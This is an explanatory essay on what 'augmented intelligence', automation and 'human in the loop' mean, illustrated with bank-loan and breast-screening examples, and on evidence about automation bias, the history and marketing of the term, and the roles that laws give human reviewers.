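# Augmented intelligence, automation and the human in the loop: what the terms promise and what the evidence shows

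## What augmentation, automation and "human in the loop" mean

Augmented intelligence is a name for artificial intelligence (AI) that stresses its role in assisting human judgement rather than replacing it. Automation, the older term, means the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person used to do. "Human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. Companies, regulators and researchers apply these terms to software that reads medical scans, sorts job applications or scores defendants, but they do not always mean the same thing by them.

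Suppose a man applies to a bank for a £10,000 loan. A statistical model, which the bank's engineers built from records of past loans, uses his income, debts and payment history to produce a score, which is an estimate of how likely he is to repay. It also recommends whether to approve or decline the loan. A loan officer opens the file, looks at the score and signs. Whatever her job title, she is the reviewer, the person who checks the system's output. If she departs from the recommendation, that is an override. If she signs without examining the file closely enough to notice an error, she is rubber-stamping.

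The bank could fairly call this augmentation because the officer still decides, and her trade union could fairly call it automation because the model now weighs income against debts, which she used to do by hand. Both words can describe the same software because automating part of a job is one way of assisting the person who does the rest.

### Advising, deciding unless stopped, deciding alone

The bank can give the model more or less control over applications. The model may only advise, in which case the officer sees its recommendation and no letter goes out until she signs. It may decide unless she stops it, so that every approval and refusal goes out at five o'clock except those she has pulled from the queue. Or it may decide alone, and the applicant gets an answer seconds after applying.

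If the officer goes home sick at noon, the afternoon's applications wait for her under the advisory arrangement. Under the veto arrangement, the model's decisions all take effect without her review, and where the model decides alone, her absence changes nothing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of loose talk about humans in loops, attributes much of the difference between such arrangements to whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person's own contribution, and whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction.

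Writers on weapons and aviation usually express this as a position relative to a loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, defines three positions that also apply well to other systems. A weapon with a human in the loop needs a human command before it uses force. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, nobody has any input. At the bank, the officer who must sign is in the loop, and the officer who can pull a letter before five o'clock is on the loop.

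These labels describe the formal arrangement, which can differ from how much control the person has in practice. Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter. The bank's staffing decisions can have the same effect. If the officer has an hour to look over 600 outgoing letters, she has six seconds for each, too little to make much use of her veto. An officer who must sign every file is in the loop by anyone's definition, but she is not much better placed if her targets leave her ten seconds per signature.

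Wilson and colleagues would prefer that people stop using the loop metaphor for decision systems. They trace it to robotics, where sensors sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to the machine's moving parts, and engineers extended this circuit to include a person. A loan decision has no such return path, because a refusal is not fed back into the payslips and credit records it was based on. The phrase is also ambiguous, because in everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means passing on news, usually without expecting them to act on it. It can therefore describe both an officer who makes the decision and one who is only told about it. The complaint is fair, though the phrase is less misleading when whoever uses it also says what happens if the human does nothing.

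In machine learning, "human in the loop" also refers to people who label training examples or correct a model's answers so that it improves. At the bank, these would be the staff who mark old applications as good or bad risks for the engineers. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a true loop, but nobody designs it as oversight. Someone who labelled data in March has no say over an application that arrives in June, and the question of whether reviewers catch errors does not apply to them.

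### Levels of automation

Engineers have long had a finer scale than in, on and out of the loop. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale had ten levels, which later writers reworded many times. The wording below follows *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, with the loan case beside each level.

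| Level | What the system does | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The officer works through the paper file herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen lists every loan and rate the bank could offer |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the three most suitable |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends approval at a given rate |
| 5 | Carries out the action if the person approves | One click sends the letter and the money |
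| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The letter leaves at five o'clock unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | She receives a list of the day's decisions |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | She can look up a decision if she thinks to |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the system's own rules call for it | She hears only about cases that the software flags |
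| 10 | Acts without human intervention | The process has no officer |

The officer is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. Above that, the terms become harder to apply. At level 7 she can reverse a refusal the next morning but cannot prevent it, and money the bank has already paid out is hard to recover. Whether she is still on the loop depends on how reversible the decision is, which the scale does not measure.

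For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA advises designers not to go beyond level 4 automation, in which the system suggests a preferred option. This advice makes sense only if people who are given a single suggestion still evaluate it for themselves.

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In a 2000 paper that most later researchers build on, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A typical lender might fully automate the scoring and the gathering of bank statements and credit records, stop at level 4 for the choice, and automate the letter. The loan officer then chooses freely, but relies on a file the system put together. If the software has matched the applicant with the unpaid debts of another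 man with the same name, she will see the debts but no sign of the mix-up. She has the control over the decision that a human in the loop should have, but it doesn't protect her against an error made two stages earlier unless she checks the original records.

### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The FAA describes it as using the machine as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, when the person should be looking for information and thinking about it. It takes two forms. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. For example, a bank's model recommends approving an application, and the officer approves it even though the latest payslip in the file shows that the applicant lost his job last month. An omission error is missing a problem because the system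 did not flag it. For example, the bank's software normally marks forged documents but misses one, and the officer does not look at the document because it has no mark.

The difference affects what a bank can do about these errors. According to the FAA, early training on automation bias may reduce commission errors among people new to a system, but is less likely to reduce omission errors, or errors by experts. A plausible reason is that the officer can avoid a commission error by checking the advice on the screen, but to avoid an omission error has to search every file for problems the system didn't flag, and nearly all files have none.

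Automation bias is more than simple laziness, because relying on automation is often sensible. According to the same FAA chapter, a rule of thumb usually serves people well. It is reasonable to make a habit of following a model that is right nineteen times in twenty, but that habit is dangerous in the one case where the model is wrong.

Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, is a loss of attention that comes from relying too much on a system, and it leads people to fail to monitor the system properly. An officer who has seen two hundred sound recommendations in a row may stop opening the payslips at all. Complacency is about how closely she watches, whereas automation bias is about what she does with the output in front of her. In practice the two overlap, and an observer who sees only a missed forgery could seldom tell which was responsible.

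Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject or underuse automated advice that is better than their own judgement. For example, the officer might override the model because she once saw it make an absurd mistake, or because she trusts her feel for an applicant's character, even though the recommendations she rejects would have turned out right more often than her own choices. The FAA's broader term, disuse, covers ignoring automation or turning it off, which counts as algorithm aversion only when the advice was better than the person's own judgement.

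An officer cannot always tell whether the advice was worth taking. If the bank receives 10,000 applications a year, 20 of them fraudulent, and its fraud alarm catches 19 of the 20 but also goes off for 5 per cent of the honest applicants, then 499 of its 518 alarms will be false. The FAA warns that people who face alarms like this come to ignore them, mistrust them or switch them off, which it calls the "cry-wolf" phenomenon. An officer who dismisses every alarm will be right about 96 per cent of the time, but she will let through all 19 frauds the system detected.

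For the same reason, we can learn little about human oversight from a count of overrides alone. An officer who never overrides may be rubber-stamping or may have an excellent model, while one who overrides every day may be catching errors or discarding good advice.

### The person, the system and the two together

To evaluate human review of a model's decisions, a bank has to compare how well the officer decides alone, the model alone, and the two together, all on the same kind of applications. Most of the disagreement about human review comes from leaving out one of these measurements. The number of model mistakes that officers caught is not enough, because it doesn't show how well any of the three performs overall.

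The arithmetic is short. Take 100 applications, each of which has a right answer, approve or decline. Let *S* be the number that the model alone gets right. The officer sees the model's recommendation and can change the outcome only by overriding it. Let *F* be the number of wrong recommendations that she fixes, and *B* the number of right ones that she breaks. The pair then gets *P* right, where

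*P* = *S* + *F* − *B*.

So the officer improves on the model only when she corrects more of its mistakes (*F*) than she introduces (*B*). People who say a human will "catch mistakes" are talking about *F* and tend to leave out *B*.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, offer two tests of successful oversight. Oversight may count as successful if the person and the system together do better than the system alone, or if they do no worse than the unaided person. An arrangement can pass one test and fail the other.

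Suppose a loan officer working alone judges 80 of 100 applications correctly, and in a good year the model alone gets 90 right. When she reviews its recommendations, she corrects 3 of its 10 mistakes but overturns 8 of its correct answers, so together they get 85 right. That is more than she would get alone but fewer than the model would. Then the economy worsens, old lending records stop being a guide to who repays, and the model alone gets only 60 right. She now corrects 14 of its 40 mistakes and overturns 4 of its correct answers. Together they get 70 right, which is better than the model alone but below the 80 she would get without it.

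Something like this happened in an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, in which doctors and final-year medical students used a system to help them classify heart sounds. They did worse than the system alone while it worked well, and worse than unaided participants once it malfunctioned.

Since the two tests are joined by an "or", the bank in the example could claim success in both years. That seems too generous, because each test is easy to pass when the baseline is poor, such as a broken model. A stricter standard compares the pair with whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues used that standard in a review of more than a hundred studies and, by Wilson and colleagues' account, found that the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. But the strict standard is not always the relevant one. If the bank's realistic alternative is to let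 the model decide alone, the pair has to beat the model to justify keeping the officer. If the alternative is to continue with officers and no model, the pair has to beat the unaided officer to justify adding the model.

Getting the numbers is harder than stating the tests. Schlicker and colleagues measured unaided performance by having half of their participants classify each recording before seeing the system's output, and a bank could ask its officers to do the same. But the bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its records don't show which refusals were wrong. The two kinds of error also do different harm. A bad approval can cost the bank £10,000, while a bad refusal mostly harms the applicant. An officer working with the model might therefore get fewer cases right than the model alone, but still avoid the mistakes that matter most to the bank or to the applicant.

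## Whether "augmented intelligence" means anything that "AI" does not

"Augmented intelligence" does not name a different kind of software from "AI". The computer company IBM and the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, have both used it for the same programs that other people call AI. The term becomes more informative if the speaker also states who acts on the output and what happens when that person does nothing, but most of the information then comes from that statement. The better argument for the term, which predates both organisations' use of it, is that engineers who set out to make people more capable may build different machines from those who set out to do without people.

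### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

*An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a textbook on control and communication by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), ends with a page on amplifying intelligence. By an amplifier, Ashby meant something that takes in a little and gives out a lot, drawing the extra from another source. When a crane driver moves a lever, for example, the crane's engine lifts the load. Ashby thought intelligence might work the same way because he took most problem-solving to be selection. A child naming an object picks the right word out of all the words there are. If a small act of selection by a person can set off a larger one by a machine, the person ends up with more selecting power than before.

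Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, quantified this with the example of a telephone call. A man who needs a plumber chooses Green over Brown, a selection of one out of two, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000) that was fully determined by his one-bit choice.

Ashby wanted a machine that would do the secretary's part for a whole economy. Its designer would specify the result, such as fewer than 100,000 people unemployed and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The machine would then reject one state of the economy after another until it reached one that met the conditions, "without further reference to the designer". That is level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system acts without human intervention. So in the original sense of the phrase, a machine can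 amplify someone's intelligence without that person being in the loop after setting the goal.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted people to stay involved in work done with computers. In 1957 he had tried to record what he did during the hours he considered work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours calculating to put six experiments into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He proposed that computers take over the searching, calculating and plotting, while people set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which the program had no routine.

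Licklider distinguished this partnership from what he called "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. The operators did whatever the engineers had failed to automate and were, he wrote, "there more to help than to be helped". Using "augmentation" loosely obscures this distinction, because both arrangements put a person beside a computer. A loan officer who only types in what the scanner couldn't read is working in a semi-automatic system, even if the bank describes the scanner as her assistant.

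Licklider also expected the partnership to end. He was willing to concede that machines would eventually do most thinking better than people, and claimed only that a "fairly long interim" would come first. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980, which left perhaps fifteen years to use the partnership once someone had built it. Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. Later admirers have tended to leave out that he thought the partnership was temporary. *Augmented intelligence vs. artificial intelligence* (Santanam, 2017) opens with his line about people and computers working "in intimate association", but starts the quotation just after the words about an interim.

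The "augmented" in "augmented intelligence" comes from *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report by the engineer Douglas Engelbart for the US Air Force's research office. By augmenting human intellect, Engelbart meant increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. In his example, an architect working at a large screen enters a floor slab and some walls, looks at the building from the road, moves it five feet and asks whether the windows will dazzle drivers. The computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6.30 on midsummer mornings, but it never proposes a design itself.

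Engelbart listed four means of augmentation: artefacts, such as computers; language, including the concepts and symbols a person thinks with; methodology (procedures and strategies); and training. He and his colleagues joked that they were looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to Ashby. They rejected the term at first because they did not plan to make anyone more intelligent. He accepted it once he understood the amplified intelligence as belonging to the whole system of a trained person together with tools, language and methods.

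Engelbart's idea is much more demanding than a label for software. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program without changing its training or procedures has changed only one of his four means of augmentation. He also accepted the term "artificial intelligence", and was content to say that it had been developing for centuries as people added to their mental powers with tools and symbols.

### IBM and the American Medical Association

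IBM took up the term in the 2010s, when it was selling a range of AI products under the name Watson. In 2016 the White House asked for comments on the future of AI. IBM's reply, in the extract that Santanam gives, links augmented intelligence to the company's own phrase "cognitive computing" and lists the technologies involved: machine learning, reasoning, language, speech and vision, human interfaces, distributed computing and new devices. A company that called its products artificial intelligence would have given much the same list, except perhaps for the human interfaces.

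Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, explained IBM's choice of term at Davos in 2017, in remarks that O'Reilly's *The True Meaning of AI* reproduces. She said that "AI" suggested replacing people and "carries some baggage with it". Her example was medical research. By her count, some 8,000 medical papers come out every day, more than any doctor can read, so a system that could read them would be doing work that no person was doing before. But this is an argument about one application. Carole Irgang, an IBM marketing executive, spoke more plainly about the name at an advertisers' conference in 2019. The marketing publication WARC reported that she wanted to "rebrand" artificial intelligence as augmented intelligence so that people would see that humans were not going away.

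The AMA gave a reason closer to Engelbart's. It adopted its first policy on the subject in June 2018, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to 'augmented intelligence,' not 'artificial intelligence,' in new policy* quotes the explanation from a May 2018 report to the AMA's trustees. According to the report, artificial intelligence is a set of computational methods for tasks that normally need human intelligence, and "augmented intelligence" is more appropriate in health care because it reflects what clinicians can do when coupled with those methods. On this reading, "artificial intelligence" refers to the software, and "augmented intelligence" refers to the doctor and the software together.

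That would have been a useful distinction, but the AMA did not keep to it. In its press release on the new policy, it wrote "augmented intelligence (AI)", keeping the old abbreviation for the new name, and AMA board member Jesse Ehrenfeld added that a clinician combined with AI can outperform either one alone. A definition can't settle that claim about results, and in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone.

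By September 2025 the AMA's web page *Artificial intelligence vs. augmented intelligence* defined augmented intelligence as "a conceptualization of artificial intelligence that focuses on AI's assistive role". By this definition, augmented intelligence is artificial intelligence described favourably. The AMA shortens both terms to "AI", so a doctor reading one of its documents cannot tell which the writer meant. The same page advertises courses on "augmented and artificial intelligence (AI)", and the policy it describes also covers insurers' use of automated decision-making systems, whose purpose need not be to assist doctors.

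Robeznieks's *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component*, an AMA news article, shows how broadly the term "augmented intelligence" can be applied. It begins with the AMA's deliberate choice of the term and quotes Ehrenfeld's reason, that in health care machines "are not acting alone". It also describes IDx-DR, the first AI application that US regulators cleared to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, autonomously, with no specialist reviewing the result. The AMA could reply that a family doctor still orders the test and looks after the patient, but by that standard every diagnostic machine is augmented intelligence as long as a doctor is involved somewhere in the patient's care.

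### One model in two jobs

Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 women a year in this way and buys a model that gives each scan a risk score. In the first year, one radiologist and the model each assess every scan, and another radiologist settles the 500 cases in which they disagree. In the second year, the hospital uses the model alone to clear the 6,000 lowest-scoring scans and keeps the first year's procedure for the other 4,000. Breast-screening trials have tested related arrangements, but the numbers here are invented.

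The hospital runs the same code in both years, and the model returns the same scores for the same images. If "augmented intelligence" named a technology, the hospital would have it in both years or in neither. The term must therefore describe how the software is deployed, and nobody can tell whether it applies by examining the software alone.

A vendor can therefore use the term without changing the product, and can keep using it whatever the hospital does. The vendor can adopt the label in the first year and has no reason to remove it in the second, when most of the women get a result that no person has looked at. Loose talk about humans in the loop, which Wilson and colleagues call "humanwashing", has the same weakness.

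The hospital might call the second year augmentation too, because its radiologists now have more time for the 4,000 difficult scans. That may well be true of the radiologists' work, but for a woman whose cancer the model missed among the 6,000, the hospital has automated the reading. A claim of augmentation is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose work is augmented and on which cases.

### What a design aim can change

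The argument from the unchanged code assumes that the model already exists. Someone first had to decide what to build, and their aim may have shaped the model.

Engelbart's programme is good evidence for this. Licklider reported at the time that a computer program could prove theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar mistakes. Researchers build such programs when they aim to reproduce a human ability. Engelbart instead asked for a machine that would let writers rearrange their old drafts quickly, because he expected easier revision to change how they thought. His laboratory went on to build the mouse and a system of linked documents that several people could edit on screen. Neither could do anything without a user, and a project to imitate human reasoning seems unlikely to have produced them.

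A mammography model could differ in the same way. If developers expect it to read alone, they will want the most accurate score they can get and a threshold for acting on it. If they expect it to work with a radiologist, they might accept lower accuracy from the model on its own if it catches the cancers that radiologists tend to miss. They might also make it mark the suspicious area, bring up earlier scans, and hide its result until the radiologist has recorded her own. A buyer can ask to see these differences in the product.

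In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford University economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that a machine built to match people becomes a substitute for them, and that workers who can be replaced cheaply lose bargaining power and eventually political influence. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. If the machine instead extends what people can do, its owner still needs them, and they can insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson thought engineers, managers and governments all had too much incentive to favor machines that imitate people, partly because US tax law taxes wages more heavily than capital.

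He also argued that automating existing tasks brings smaller gains than making new ones possible. If an inventor had automated every task in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had pots and tunics without labour, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before.

The weakness in the case for the term is that a designer's aim doesn't bind the buyer. Our hospital could buy a model whose designers carefully planned the radiologist's part, then use it to clear scans without a radiologist by ignoring the marked areas and relying on the score. A design aim protects the person's role only where something else enforces it, such as a contract, a law or a rule about who pays for mistakes. Robeznieks describes one such rule, an AMA policy that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for harm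 that comes directly from system failure or misdiagnosis. IDx-DR's inventor, Michael Abramoff, agreed, saying that a company that claims its product does what a specialist does has to assume liability, as a doctor would. The rule gives the difference between "augmented" and "autonomous" financial consequences, because a vendor whose product only advises can leave much of the liability with the doctor.

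### How augmentation turns into automation

The management scholars Raisch and Krakowski used "augmentation" to mean close collaboration between people and machines on a task. In *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021), they disagreed with business books that advised managers to prefer it to automation. They doubted that organisations could choose augmentation and keep to it, and argued that the two depend on each other over time.

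In its first year, the hospital collects 10,000 cases in which a radiologist and the model read the same scan. Managers use those records to see which scores almost never go with a cancer, so that they can set the threshold for the second year. The radiologists' work with the model is augmentation while they do it, but it also produces the evidence for taking them off 6,000 scans. If they disagreed with the model more often at low scores, the hospital might keep them on those scans.

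The change can go the other way too. Suppose the hospital replaces its scanners in the third year and the new images differ slightly from the old ones. The model's track record is now a poor guide, so the managers put a radiologist back on every scan until the model has a new record. Raisch and Krakowski expected people to return to a task whenever conditions change or an automated process starts to fail. They also thought that automating one task creates new work for people in adjacent tasks. Ashby gave a similar example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature by hand, but they may manage it as mechanics looking after 2,000 air conditioners.

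The argument is theoretical, so it does not show how often or how fast augmentation gives way to automation. Some forms of augmentation look fairly stable. A law can require a doctor's signature indefinitely, and cancers in unusual patients may stay too rare for anyone to build up the record that automation needs. But the argument does imply that a vendor's claim to augment radiologists, even if true now, does not tell them whether the system will still work that way next year. If the system records their decisions, those records help determine whether it will.

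### Tests of the difference

The term "augmentation" is informative only if some uses of AI don't qualify as augmentation. The AMA makes this distinction in its Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the list of codes US doctors use to bill insurers for medical services. In the early 2020s it added Appendix S, which classifies services that involve AI as assistive, augmentative or autonomous according to the work the machine does for the doctor, and divides the autonomous class into three levels. The table paraphrases the classes and applies them to breast screening.

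| Class | What the machine does | What the doctor does | In breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing them | Interprets and reports | The program circles bright spots on the scan |
| Augmentative | Analyses or measures, with a clinically meaningful output | Interprets and reports | The program gives a risk score and the radiologist writes the report |
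| Autonomous, level I | Reaches a conclusion and offers options | Must act before anything happens | The program drafts an all-clear letter and waits for a signature |
| Autonomous, level II | Reaches a conclusion and starts to act on it, with an alert or a chance to override | Can override | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the radiologist stops it |
| Autonomous, level III | Reaches a conclusion and starts to act on it | Must take the initiative to contest it | The letter goes out, and the radiologist reopens the case only if she thinks to |

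The hospital's first year is augmentative. In the second year, the 4,000 higher-scoring scans stay in that class, and the other 6,000 move to autonomous level II or III, depending on whether anyone has a real chance to stop the letter. The classes apply to the service rather than the program, so one model can fall under two of them on the same morning. The AMA's general term blurs this distinction because "augmented intelligence" covers all five rows of the table, only one of which is "augmentative".

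Appendix S can identify a service that has no reviewer, but the boundary between augmentative and autonomous level I is harder to enforce because both require a doctor to act before anything happens. They differ in whether the doctor interprets the scan or merely approves the machine's interpretation, and a bill does not record that. A radiologist who glances at a score and signs a normal report in four seconds would still count as having interpreted the scan.

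Economists have a different test. Two inputs are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases it. Write *q* for the price of a reading by the model and *H* for the hours of radiologists' work that the hospital wants to buy at the going wage. Then

the model is a substitute if ∂*H*/∂*q* > 0, and a complement if ∂*H*/∂*q* < 0.

Before the hospital bought the model, radiologists did 20,000 readings for every 10,000 scans, not counting extra readings when two radiologists disagreed. In the first year with the model they did 10,500, one for each scan and 500 to settle disagreements. An arrangement that would count as augmentative under Appendix S therefore removed nearly half of the reading. If 400 of the 500 disagreements concerned the higher-scoring scans, the second year needs only 4,400 readings. At that rate, the programme would have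 to screen more than 45,000 women to need as many readings as it did at the start. In a country where one radiologist reads each scan, using the same model as a second reader would replace nobody and might add work.

The economists' test and the billing classes therefore give different results for the first year, and neither is wrong, because the test concerns the demand for labour and the classes concern who has to act before a decision takes effect. A radiologist can still make the final decision on every scan while half of her colleagues lose their jobs. Organisations that say their AI "augments people rather than replacing them" often mean to promise that people will keep both their authority and their jobs, but each promise needs its own evidence.

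Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has tried to measure augmentation in practice. Its Anthropic Economic Index uses a model to sort samples of conversations with Claude into five patterns of interaction. Two count as automation: "directive", in which the user hands over a task with little further exchange, and "feedback loop", in which the user mostly passes back results, such as error messages, until the task is done. The other three count as augmentation: "task iteration", in which the user and Claude refine a piece of work together; "learning", in which the user wants to understand something; and "validation", in which the user asks for a check on work they have already done.

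In the September 2025 edition, automation was slightly ahead of augmentation on Anthropic's consumer service, with about 49 per cent of conversations to 47. In the January 2026 edition, which used conversations from the previous November, augmentation led again by 52 to 45. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, automation stood at 77 per cent in the September edition. The higher figure makes sense, because a program that sends Claude a thousand invoices overnight has no user present to refine the results.

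These shares describe how people talk to the model and leave out what they do after the conversation. Suppose the hospital had a chatbot that could read mammograms. If a radiologist writes her own opinion and asks the chatbot to check it, the index classes this as validation, a form of augmentation, even if she then accepts whatever it says. If a colleague asks it for a full report, the index classes this as directive, a form of automation, even if she then checks every line against the scan. The second-year scans that go straight from the hospital's software would also be classed as directive, although nobody reviews them. A rising share of augmentation therefore doesn't show that people are catching more errors.

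Of the three, the billing classes come closest to what people seem to want from the word, because they depend on what has to happen before a result reaches the patient. A hospital could state the same facts in a sentence without using "augmented" or "AI".

### Whether the name changes how people treat a system

Rometty and Irgang both supposed that a different name would change how people felt about the technology. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether names have this effect in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* In their first experiment, 397 people, mostly from the UK, each saw one of ten terms and rated what it stood for: algorithm, automated system, artificial intelligence, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, technical system, robot or sophisticated statistical model. "Augmented intelligence" was not on the list.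 The closest term was "decision support system", which also presents the machine as an assistant.

The names affected first impressions. Participants thought "artificial intelligence" was more complex and more competent than a "decision support system". Differences between the terms explained 18 per cent of the variation in perceived competence and 44 per cent in familiarity. But when Langer and colleagues asked how well the system would do thirteen tasks compared with a human, including medical diagnosis and reading X-rays, the ratings for the other terms did not differ significantly from those for "artificial intelligence". They suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to think of every system as "not a human". It is also possible that a concrete task gives people a better basis for judgement than a name.

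The second experiment, with 622 people, tested six of the terms and a human manager. Participants read about a worker called Chris, whose job or performance rating depended on a decision by the manager or the system. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and they rated the algorithm and the statistical model as fairer. But the effect depended on the task. The statistical model got the best ratings of any system for judging Chris's performance and the worst for assigning him work. The name had no effect on answers to seven questions about how just the procedure was.

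This gives IBM's marketers some support, since people did seem to trust a system somewhat less when it was called "artificial intelligence". It does not show that an assistive name would restore that trust. The second experiment tested six terms, and "decision support system" was not one of them. Langer and colleagues had used a language model to group terms by similarity of meaning, then kept one from each group and added "algorithm" and "robot". "Decision support system" was in the same group as "automated system", and they kept the latter. The stories also told every participant that the system decided "autonomously without human intervention", so the experiment could not have tested a name for systems that assist.

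Ratings of trust are some way from behaviour, too. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, measured whether people acted on the advice. They asked 115 people in one study whether they would prefer a human's advice or that of a system under various names, and assigned 568 people in another to one of several names. The tasks were predicting stock prices and judging romantic attraction. To see how far people followed the advice they used a standard measure, the weight of advice:

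weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first predicts a price of £100, receives advice of £120 and settles on £110 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot", and preferred the algorithm in both tasks. A name can therefore change how much people rely on a machine's advice, though relying on it more helps only when the advice is good. The comparison did not include the term "augmented intelligence".

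The name "augmented intelligence" might make a radiologist rely on the system less, by reminding her that the judgement is hers, or more, by reassuring her that it was designed to be safe to rely on. A hospital could test this by giving two groups of radiologists the same scores, some of them wrong, labelled "augmented intelligence" for one group and "AI" for the other, and counting how many of the wrong scores each group followed.

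## What laws and policies expect the human in the loop to do

Laws that require a human in the loop rarely state what that person is for. The obvious purpose is to catch the machine's mistakes, but lawmakers may also want someone to take responsibility for the decision, treat the person affected with respect, or slow the machine down. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the US law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine such roles and argue that nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked unless lawmakers know which role they intend.

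### The reviewer's possible jobs

The most familiar job for the human in the loop is correcting errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit later found an error rate of 93 per cent, and 44 per cent of the accusations that a human had reviewed were also wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers contributed, but the accusations were still unreliable after review. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

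A reviewer may also have to recognize when a model that is right in general is wrong for a particular person. Suppose a program estimates the risk of an operation assuming that surgeons can give the patient blood. The estimate will be wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows this can adjust it. But every case is unusual in some way, and a reviewer who adjusts them all loses one of the main advantages of using a model, its consistency across similar cases.

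Another reason to involve a person is to have someone answer for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues think this can be fair if the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. If she doesn't, she may be what other researchers call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for something she could not affect, or a "moral crumple zone". The second term compares her to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because blaming her protects the reputations of the machine and the people who designed and bought it.

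Human involvement can also be a way of respecting the person affected. On the strong version of this argument, a machine that makes an important decision about someone reduces them to their data, and only a human decision-maker avoids that. On the weaker version, people deserve a chance to explain their circumstances and contest the decision, and a human reviewer can give them that chance.

A reviewer's slowness can also be useful. Computers make high-frequency trades in fractions of a second, so if regulators required a person to approve each one, traders would lose most of the advantage of speed.

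Involving a person can also make a decision look legitimate. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI contributed to it. Ideally, the reviewer explains the actual reasons for the machine's output, as French administrative law requires. Otherwise she may invent reasons afterwards, or she may only show that the organisation has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues call this last role a "stand-in" and suspect it is common.

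The other roles on their list are more practical. A person may take over when the machine breaks down, as a pilot does when the autopilot fails, or may pass information between the machine and its users. A person may also be there to keep her job, which they call the "warm body" role. They find the AMA's preference for "augmented intelligence" entirely predictable, since doctors value their jobs. They object that professionals often present protecting jobs as correcting errors. If errors were the real concern, lawmakers could consider requiring a better model instead.

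These jobs need different powers. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to absorb blame may only need to be present. One who has to explain a decision needs to know how the machine reached it, but doesn't need to be able to change it.

Suppose the bank's model refuses a man a loan because of debts that belong to someone else with the same name. One officer phones him and justifies the refusal by explaining that the debts counted against him, but she can't change it in the computer system. Another officer spots the mix-up and corrects it by approving the loan, without explaining anything to him. A third signs the refusal unread. When he complains, the bank disciplines her, so she answers for the outcome, although with ten seconds per file she had little chance of improving it.

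### Three approaches in 41 policies

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents from around the world to find out what governments had asked for in practice. They included laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on the risk scores that US criminal courts and one child welfare agency use. He found the documents by searching, so his counts show which approaches were common in them, not how common those approaches are among governments in general.

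Twenty of the documents, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Kenya and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while Brazil permits them but gives the people affected some protections. A common protection is the right to have a human review the decision afterwards. An organisation can avoid these rules, at least on a literal reading, by adding a reviewer who does nothing.

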